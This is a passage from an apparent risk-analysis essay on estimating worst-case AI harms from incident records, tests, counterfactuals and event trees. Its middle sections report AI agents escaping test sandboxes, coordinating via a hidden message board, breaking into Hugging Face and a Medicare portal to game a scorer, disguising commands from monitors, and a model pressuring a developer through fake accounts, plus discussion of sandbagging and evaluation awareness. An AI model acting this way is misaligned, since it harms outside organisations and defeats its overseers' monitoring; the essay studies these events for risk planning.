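They tested it on a language model that had to keep a password secret. Only 0.32% of the prompts were of the most dangerous kind, so a test of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none. Their training method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, which makes the typical error nearly eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, cut it by a factor of less than 6. The advantage was less clear for an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. There the method cut the squared error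 by a factor of 14, about the same as training the agent to do its job better. With a statistical correction added to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for the method and 26 for the alternative. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the method cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were artificial. More importantly for unprecedented harm, Schwarzer and Niekum tested the trained models only on kinds of input that the training had included. A developer could use the method to make a known kind of rare failure more predictable, but the training set would not include a failure that nobody has thought of.

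### Tests that run out of difficulty

Capability tests can fail to set an upper limit because the model does too well on them. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to provide a quick upper bound on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. METR reported that it could not bound the model's capabilities with those tasks, so it would need to build harder ones.

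METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on mistakes it had seen the model make, such as misreading subtle instructions, on the general trend across models, and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. That may well have been right, but it was an estimate of how far the trend had progressed, and the tests alone would have been consistent with a much more capable model.

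When a model fails a task, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have elicited it badly. The model could also be holding back on purpose, in which case more tasks of the same kind would be useless as a check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models are better at acting covertly than the company believes.

### Staged settings and real ones

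Testers usually want to see how a model would behave in real use, but they can't let it attack a real company, so they build a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when this arrangement failed. An evaluation partner had told Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

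The intrusions were real, so in the OECD's terms a test of a hazard may have turned into an incident. But the intrusions don't show what the models would have done if they had known the targets were real. Finding the four cases was also harder than Anthropic expected. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a group of tests that also had internet access, which included one of the incidents. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

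A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) covers an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, and Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. If better training explains the change, the danger has fallen, but if the models became better at noticing evaluations, the danger may be no lower and the tests are less informative.

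Running more tests of the same kind cannot settle this. A million runs without harmful behaviour would show very little if the model recognised each one as a test, and the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues would carry the same error into its forecast for a billion runs. Anthropic concedes in its report that its models may be aware of evaluations more often than it believes.

### A trial with 153 novices

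With biological weapons, a model's answer is an especially long way from real harm, because a person who gets correct instructions still has to carry them out in a laboratory. Models do very well on written biology tests, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used a randomised trial to test whether that translated into practical help.

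A study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The rest could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

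Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. In this case, informed people considerably overestimated the danger from AI, whereas critics of incident records worry about underestimating it.

The null result is weaker evidence than it looks because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with these completion rates had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. At the top of that range, about 17% of novices with language models would finish, compared with 6.6% of those without them.

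Other results suggested that the models helped modestly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance (P = 0.059). People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. A statistical analysis of all the tasks together estimated that their success rate was 1.4 times that of the other group, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

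For a planner trying to draw conclusions about later models, the reasons for failure are more useful than the headline numbers. Some failures were physical. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it, and a better chatbot might not change that much. Other failures came from the models, which often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Those errors could disappear with the next release, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems that had already reduced them by the time their paper was published.

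The trial also measured the average effect on ordinary novices, and a worst case would more likely involve someone unusual. A trained biologist can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so the same model might help an expert far more. But the trial was easier than a real attack, because the researchers supplied the laboratory, simplified some of the tasks and never asked anyone to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The trial supports a narrower claim, that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks.

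### When tests exaggerate

Most of these gaps can hide danger, but tests can also make a model look worse than it is in everyday use. Jones and colleagues note that testers who search for the input most likely to produce a behaviour can find cases too rare to come up in practice. When they used their forecasts to plan automated red-teaming, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the overestimate grew the further they extrapolated.

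People probably exaggerate red-team findings most often by misreading a percentage. In the adversarial tests that Axios described, Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. If one ordinary session in 10,000 put the model in a comparable situation, it would try to escape in 1.5 sessions per million. A reader who took the test result as an everyday rate would overestimate that rate by a factor of 10,000. The model would still make about 150 attempts in 100 million sessions.

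Testers also often switch off safeguards, as in the biology trial and Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. The results overstate what a typical customer could get from the released product. Switching safeguards off is the right choice for finding out what the model could do if they failed, as long as nobody quotes the results as a description of normal use.

Inflated frequencies are a bigger problem for an insurer setting premiums than for a planner setting a severity ceiling, because the planner mainly needs to know whether an outcome is plausible. But the planner can still err by treating a behaviour that appeared only after an exhaustive search as a realistic threat.

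### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies must use all this evidence to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low as of July 2026. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

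Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

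So the reviewers accepted the conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it, which is a coherent position. A doctor can think that a patient is probably healthy because the patient is young, even if the blood test was useless, but that reason for reassurance weakens as the patient ages. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar verdict on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

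These assessments also rely on past experience more than the word "testing" suggests. Anthropic argued, partly from its experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment was unlikely in its new ones, even though it warned in the same report that models' capabilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. In its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but said it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. A planner who treats the incident record and an expert safety review as independent sources may therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

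The researcher Ajeya Cotra thinks the field has no settled methods for this kind of assessment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months, and that good scores on companies' alignment tests may only show that the models learned in training to game the tests. If so, the estimated risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and every new model requires a new estimate. Anthropic's August report included Mythos 5, and METR's hardest tasks had already failed to find the upper limit of that model's capabilities in June.

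## When a new capability has no history

The fourth premise of the case for concern, that statistics can't fill the gaps in the incident record when capabilities are new, is true only for a narrow kind of new capability. Developers call almost every improvement in a model a new capability, but most improvements leave the record usable.

### More use, higher rates and new routes

AI can start doing more harm because people use it more, because it causes a known harm more often, or because it can cause harm by a new route. A route is the series of steps from what a system does to somebody's injury or loss, and it is new if no system could complete one of those steps during the period the record covers. That can be hard to prove, so a practical test is whether the record should have contained at least one such event, given how much people used AI at the time.

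The expected number of losses larger than x in a year is

N(x) = E × r × S(x)

where E is the amount of use, r is the number of incidents per unit of use, and S(x) is the share of incidents that cost more than x. More use raises E, and a higher rate raises r. Neither changes S(x), which is the part that analysts estimate from the sizes of past incidents. A new route adds a second term, with its own use, rate and severity:

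N(x) = E₁ × r₁ × S₁(x) + E₂ × r₂ × S₂(x)

Suppose people give AI systems 10 million tasks a year, one task in 10,000 causes an incident, and one incident in 10,000 costs more than $1 billion.

| What changes | Incidents a year | Losses above $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Ten times as much use | 10,000 | 1 |
| Five times the rate | 5,000 | 0.5 |
| A new route, with five incidents a year, one in five of them above $1 billion | 1,005 | 1.1 |

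An analyst who tracked use and incident rates could work out the effects of more use or a higher rate from the old record. But the figures for the new route are invented, and the analyst could not get real ones from that record. The new route also adds only 0.5% to the number of incidents, so an analyst watching the total would probably miss it, even though billion-dollar losses had become 11 times as common.

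The estimates that need no model of the tail fail in the same way. The chance that the next m incidents include a new worst case is m/(n + m) only if every ordering of the incidents' sizes is equally likely. A tenfold growth in use raises m but does not make a loss from 2028 more likely to be the largest than a loss from 2026. If the 2028 loss came by a new and more destructive route, however, it is more likely to be the largest, and the formula underestimates the chance of a new worst case. The rule of three fails completely for a new route, because two thousand incidents without a catastrophe limit the rate of catastrophe only for routes that were open at the time. A route that was closed had zero trials, so the rule's upper limit of 3 divided by the number of trials is undefined.

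Some changes are harder to classify. Losses by an existing route may grow steadily, for instance because companies give agents access to bigger bank accounts. That changes S(x), but an analyst can model it as a trend because the older losses are still informative. More use can also open a new route. If thousands of companies depend on one model, a single fault can affect all of them at once, which could not have happened when each used a different system.

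### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found flaws in the company's research systems, used them to exchange messages and get online, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. For the test, OpenAI had turned off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products.

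OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine the week from 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the two groups identified 1,200 agents that had used the improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving its problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it into accepting those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

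OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found out on 20 July that its agents were responsible and said so publicly on 21 July, although California's law on frontier models did not require it to.

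Whether this was a new route depends on what a planner wants to estimate. An insurer covering Hugging Face has seen many intrusions in which someone steals credentials and copies private data, and the cost to the victim doesn't depend much on whether the intruder is human. Records of cyber losses could still be a fair guide to that cost, if adjusted for a higher rate of attack. But someone estimating the worst that could happen when a company loses control of its models had no comparable event to start from. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), observers described the attack as the first real-world case of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

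### What the public record held beforehand

Anyone following the news in June 2026 had some reason to expect trouble. In December 2025, OpenAI warned that its next models could pose high cybersecurity risks, and the OECD's monitor logged this as a hazard (*OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models*, 2025). In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. Booth writes that the company found out after one of its researchers received an email from the model.

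About three weeks before the attack, intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away. They described the threat as "malicious actors" exploiting software flaws, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. A company that acted on this warning would have prepared for hostile hackers rather than for a test at a well-known AI company.

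AI safety advocates had come closer. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, writes that they had long worried about an AI escaping its testing environment and causing damage outside. That describes the attack fairly well but leaves out its scale. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) of having expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or several working under one original agent. Cotra had the right type of event in mind but badly underestimated its scale, despite having a job that included thinking about such scenarios.

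### The warnings inside OpenAI

People inside OpenAI had much more information. According to a New York Times report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), two employees told executives months before the attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response.

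In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff who responded traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. Axios reports that the on-call staff decided not to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the internal service that hosted the board. OpenAI's security team repaired and rebuilt the service, unintentionally erasing the board. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another board.

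OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Other staff had seen the board in May and again in June, so this was mostly a failure to pass on information. OpenAI's accounts differ on how serious that failure was. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out that OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the early signals "should" have triggered an earlier response, but in its full technical report wrote only that they "could" have. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

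METR and Redwood Research could not check how OpenAI handled the earlier warnings, because their review began on 7 July. The evidence on May and June comes from OpenAI, the company under investigation, apart from the employees' account.

The executives' reported reply resembles TEPCO's decision not to change its defences after its own analysts had modelled a much higher wave. If the employees are right, a better incident database would have made little difference, because the executives already had a warning and put the schedule first.

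### How the databases recorded it

The AI Incident Database covers the attack in a single entry, *Incident 1604*, which is dated 11 July and contains 12 reports. The database's editors inferred the date from Hugging Face's statement that the intruder had been active over the previous weekend. Some of the reports cover the agents' other victims, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. The entry also links to Hugging Face's account, in which the company called the intrusion "different from anything we had handled before".

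The OECD's monitor has at least three entries on the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* classifies it as an incident, with economic and reputational harm to a business. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is dated 21 July. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) appeared in late August and combines the break-in with separate cases at Anthropic and Meta in a single entry. The monitor therefore counts the same break-in several times.

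The harm categories are accurate but of little use for setting a severity ceiling. A planner who searched the monitor for deaths or damage to critical infrastructure would not find the Hugging Face attack, and a search for economic harm would return it among thousands of ordinary losses. Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. The categories describe only the harm the agents did to the company they happened to choose and don't indicate what the same agents could have done to a different target.

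### Could the record have raised the ceiling?

On one reading, the attack had plenty of precursors, and people who used incident data better would have made higher worst-case estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the attack was in some sense neither new nor surprising, because AI systems had been finding odd ways to cheat on benchmarks for years and had recently become as good at hacking as the best humans. Combining the two makes a model that hacks in order to cheat. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while". METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically.

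On the other reading, the public record contained no sign of anything this serious. A researcher at Georgetown's CSET told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a cyber operation by a language model. Cotra considers it far more severe than any previously public misalignment incident. Six months earlier, a typical public case was one agent editing a software test so that it would pass, or opening an answer file it was not supposed to see.

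Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different records in mind. The public could not see most of the best precursors, which were inside OpenAI. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company says that before the attack it saw early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways, and it points to three documents in which it reported them. At least one of these appears to be a post that Booth dates to 20 July, a week after the break-in. METR's count of 44 also came out after the attack, so it doesn't show how many of the cases a planner could have read about in June.

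The reading that stresses precursors is right about the type of event. Someone who knew about the Mythos email and AI's progress in hacking could have predicted that a model would escape from a test and reach another company. But this prediction doesn't come from incident statistics, because the earlier cases had caused little or no harm and left an analyst no trend in losses to extrapolate. Those cases are useful for asking what the same behaviour would lead to in a more capable model. Even then, an analyst would probably have imagined one agent, or a few, instead of 700 working together.

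### Was it a one-off?

A planner can also keep an old worst-case estimate by treating a surprising event as a one-off. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents. In *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), the security company Malwarebytes interpreted this to mean that OpenAI regarded the attack as an isolated event. But the employee who spoke to Booth a few days earlier had described the situation very differently.

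Later disclosures undermined the view that the attack was an isolated event. OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it has since released, had reproduced one of the attacks on Hugging Face. In a separate test on 19 July, another internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. By late August, OpenAI was calling the attack a "warning shot".

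A better argument for treating the attack as unusual is that it happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had given the agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That is reassuring about how often such an attack might happen, but it doesn't show that the next one would be smaller.

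If the attack was the first event by a new route, the formula for record-breaking events applies again, with n = 1. The next event of the same kind has a 1/2 chance of being worse, and there is a 4/5 chance that at least one of the next four will be. These odds assume later models are no more capable than the ones OpenAI was testing in July, so they are probably too low. A planner who had just raised the ceiling to match the attack would have little reason to expect later events to stay below it for long.

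Cotra thinks another jump of the same size is possible. In August, Cotra wrote that within six months leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, which could plausibly grow into a takeover. This is one investigator's judgement, and the later steps toward a takeover depend on companies and governments handing over more and more of their work to AI. Still, it shows how much one new event can change an informed person's estimate of the worst case.

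### Weaknesses in cryptography

At Hugging Face, people learned what the models could do from the damage. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a capability with no known victims. In a joint statement, they said that each company had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods on which internet security depends, while testing models it had not yet released (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they existed long before anyone found them. The companies say that the flaws pose no immediate danger to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

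In the OECD's terms this is a hazard, and the harm record contains nothing to compare it with. Outsiders can't easily estimate the worst case from first principles either. That depends on which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost, who else could discover it and how quickly organisations can switch to something safer. The companies have not named the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have good reason, since publishing the methods would help attackers, but their secrecy leaves everyone else dependent on the judgement of the two companies and the officials they consulted.

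On 2 December, the National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement the same day from three federal bodies, including that agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. They are compatible if the first is mainly about severity and the second about timing, because an attack can be years away and still be disastrous.

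The companies' precautions roughly indicate how much harm they think is possible. Both have moved up their switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due to finish earlier. Companies seldom rush an expensive migration to prevent a minor loss, so they presumably consider serious harm plausible. The worst case could still be anything from a costly nuisance to a failure of systems that billions of people use.

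There had been a precursor in research, though not in any record of harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day, was fairly optimistic. He argued that since the internet was already moving to new algorithms, there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking them, unless it broke all the alternatives too.

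One encouraging part of the cryptography case is that defenders now have some time to act, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses by testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. People can therefore raise an estimate of worst-case harm before an incident occurs, provided somebody has thought to test for the capability.

### Do small incidents come first?

Defenders of incident records can reply that capabilities grow gradually. On this view, a model that can barely do something dangerous will do a little damage before a later model does a lot, giving planners time to raise their worst-case estimates. The history of the Hugging Face attack gives this argument some support. OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour partly to reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way its trainers did not intend. Researchers have seen reward hacking for at least a decade.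 Complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The first message on the board, on 12 May, was only a request for a missing file. Agents reached the internet two weeks later and got into Hugging Face in July.

Small incidents are a reliable warning only if harm grows roughly in step with ability. It may not when the harm requires many steps in a row, as in an attack that takes 20 steps and does no damage unless all of them succeed.

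| Chance of success at each step | Chance that all 20 succeed | Successful attacks in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 |
| 70% | 1 in 1,250 | 8 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | 1,216 |

Ability improves steadily in this example, but harm goes from very rare to routine. At the 50% stage, an incident database would probably be empty, but a log of failed attempts would include about 313 of the 10,000 that got through the first five steps and about 10 that got through the first ten. If capabilities grow gradually, the early warnings may be in records of hazards and near misses, which many collections of harm reports leave out.

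Cryptography may be a more extreme case. Suppose breaking a code costs $10 trillion, and researchers cut the cost tenfold every year. Nobody can afford the attack in the first two years, and few can in the third. After six years it costs $10 million, which many governments and some criminals could pay. Progress was steady throughout, but the code's users would have suffered no losses for most of that time.

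The small incidents also have to happen early enough. Suppose models go through a stage when they can cause minor harm but not major harm, and minor incidents during that stage happen at random about once every three months. If the stage lasts a year, there is a 98% chance of at least one warning. If it lasts a month, the chance is only 28%. The agents' first unauthorised internet access came 46 days before they got into Hugging Face's servers. That might be enough time for a company that was watching closely, but the public learned about the earlier signs only after the attack.

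Somebody then has to notice the small incidents, recognise what they have in common and tell the people who set the ceiling. OpenAI's staff noticed the incidents in May and June, but future agents may make even that step harder. In about 7% of the transcripts the outside investigators examined, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but the same tricks would mislead a human reading the transcript. Cotra doubts that the next warning will be as clear.

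Finally, whoever causes the harm must have no reason to wait. A faulty chatbot can give bad advice whether the stakes are high or low, so minor cases are likely to turn up first. But a spy agency that could break a widely used code would have good reason to keep that ability secret and save it for the most valuable target, because a small attack might alert the victims and prompt them to change the code.

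These conditions hold quite well for self-driving cars, where minor crashes far outnumber fatal ones and US regulators require companies to report them. They held only partly for OpenAI's agents, whose early misbehaviour was visible inside one company for about six weeks. They may not hold at all for broken cryptography, where the first recorded incident could also be one of the worst.

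## Building worst cases from scenarios

If the first recorded incident could be one of the worst, planners can't wait for an incident to be recorded before preparing for it. They can use scenarios to estimate harm by working through the steps that would lead to it. The method closest to the record changes a few details of a real event. Event trees move further from the record by building a possible disaster out of smaller steps, some of which have happened before. Expert elicitation is further still, because it uses experts' estimates for numbers that nobody has measured.

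### How a past event could have been worse

A downward counterfactual is a thought about how a past event could have turned out worse. After a disaster, people more often think about how it could have gone better. *Reimagining history* (2017), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the modelling company RMS, proposed using downward counterfactuals systematically. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for insurers, wrote it with two co-authors.

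One case in the Lloyd's report is a theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016, when hackers sent orders for $951 million from the bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Fed had paid out $101 million when its security systems stopped a payment to a bank on Jupiter Street in the Philippines, because Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker on a sanctions watch-list. A spelling error in a payment request saved $20 million of that, so a record of past losses would show about $81 million. An insurer setting a severity ceiling would do better to start from $951 million, since only luck prevented the larger loss. The report suggests that insurers record such near misses in an alternative claims book.

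Sometimes an analyst can also estimate the odds of a worse version of an event. In February 2013, a four-foot storm surge hit Boston at low tide. It had about a one in six chance of arriving at high tide and causing a once-in-a-century flood. In 2004, forecasters at one stage gave Hurricane Ivan a 25% chance of striking New Orleans as an extreme storm. Ivan turned away, but Hurricane Katrina devastated the city the next year.

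Even a complete and accurate record can mislead, because chance affects which events occur. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2021) describes history as "just one realization of what might have happened". The Lloyd's report demonstrates this with a simulation in which the true frequency of hurricanes is known. Over 110 simulated years, an average of 4.4 hurricanes of the strongest category reached land, but any number from one to ten was consistent with the same underlying frequency. A planner who had seen one such storm would probably set a much lower worst-case estimate than a planner who had seen nine.

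Woo turned the idea into a procedure in *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events*. Analysts start with a real event and look for a change that would have increased the loss by, say, 10%. They keep looking for further changes until nobody can suggest another plausible way to make things worse. Woo recommends doing this in a group, with people taking turns. Twenty-eight participants tried it at a workshop in Singapore in 2019.

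Woo's best-known example begins in October 1999, when an EgyptAir pilot deliberately crashed a passenger jet into the Atlantic after taking off from New York. The loss would have been worse if the plane had come down near the coast and killed people in boats, worse again if it had crashed in Queens, and worse still if the pilot had turned back and flown into a Manhattan skyscraper. These three changes turn a real crash into something very like the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to an aide, Osama bin Laden had much the same thought when he heard about the crash.

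Woo chose those changes already knowing the outcome. An analyst in 2000 could have changed the same crash in hundreds of other ways, nearly all of them leading to disasters that never happened. This is a serious weakness when predicting the next attack, but less serious when setting a severity ceiling, because the planner needs to know how bad such an event could get, not which version will occur.

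A bigger problem is that the search ends when participants run out of ideas they find plausible, and what they find plausible may depend on what they have already seen. A group that has read only about minor AI incidents could stop too early, and the incident record would then still anchor its estimate.

### Variations on the Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent's task was to research medical spending. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI's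 *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the episode happened during internal training and evaluation.

OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that the agent had made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept its access. An incident database would list this as an intrusion with little direct harm.

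A downward counterfactual search might produce the variations below. All are invented, and no public evidence shows that any of them was possible on this server.

| What changes | How the outcome gets worse | What an investigator would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overwrites data instead of creating a test file | Officials and researchers rely on false figures | Which files the agent could change |
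| The settings contain a password for another system | The agent moves from statistics to patient records | Which other systems the server could reach |
| The agent leaves itself a way back in | Someone else finds it and uses it | Whether the logs would show the hidden access |
| A criminal finds the flaw first | The intruder steals data or demands a ransom | Whether anyone else had used the flaw |

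The second variation has the highest worst-case estimate, because most Australians use Medicare, but it is also the easiest to rule out. If the server held only statistical tables and had no connection to patient records, the planner can discard this variation and base a lower estimate on how the system was built rather than on a lack of past cases.

The search also makes use of facts that hardly mattered at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The delay did little damage because the agent had apparently left. If it had kept its access, or left a way in for others, an intruder could have had access for nearly three months.

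An attack on several agencies at once is also plausible. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the breaches also affected Victoria's health department and the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales. OpenAI says it has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff to the breaches. Those measures make a repeat at OpenAI less likely, but they would not limit the damage from another developer's agent.

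This method only works when there is a past event to vary. It works well for Medicare and would have worked for the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody has publicly reported a near miss from the newly discovered cryptographic weaknesses. For harms with no reported incident, planners have to construct the sequence of events themselves.

### Event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches wherever a safeguard or a person could stop it. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both belong to probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear plants and aerospace. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 US study of reactor safety.

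Suppose criminals use AI in 100 attempts a year to attack water utilities. One attempt in ten gets into a utility's office network. Of those, one in 20 reaches the equipment that controls the water, and one in five of those causes a serious outage. The expected number of outages is

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1 a year,

or one every ten years. Nobody needs to have seen such an outage to make this calculation. The number of attempts and the first probability could come from records of ordinary break-ins, where data are much better.

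But if each of the three probabilities could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the errors could multiply to make the estimate wrong by a factor of 27. The range would then be about 0.004 outages a year, or one every 270 years, to 2.7 a year. Those extremes require all three errors to go the same way. If the errors were independent, and each probability had a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, the combined range would be roughly 0.015 to 0.67 outages a year. The wider range is safer if the same people supplied all three probabilities, because someone who underestimates AI's hacking ability will probably do so at every step.

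Each probability also has to be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose 10% of attackers can pass each of three barriers. If passing one barrier doesn't change the chance of passing the next, one attacker in 1,000 gets through all three. If the same skilled 10% can pass every barrier, one in ten gets through. Treating the barriers as independent in the second case would make the estimate 100 times too low, even if every individual figure were right.

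To find a severity ceiling, the planner has to extend the tree to include the losses. Suppose engineers contain three-quarters of the outages at a cost of $50 million each, while the rest spread to neighbouring utilities and cost $2 billion each. The larger loss then happens once every 40 years. Allowing for the full factor of 27, the true interval could be anywhere from 18 months to 1,080 years. At either extreme, an insurer that reserves for any loss more likely than once in 2,000 years should reserve for the $2 billion loss.

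A missing branch may therefore distort the estimated ceiling more than rough probabilities would. If nobody thought of outages spreading between utilities, the worst loss in the tree would be $50 million, and better probabilities would not raise it.

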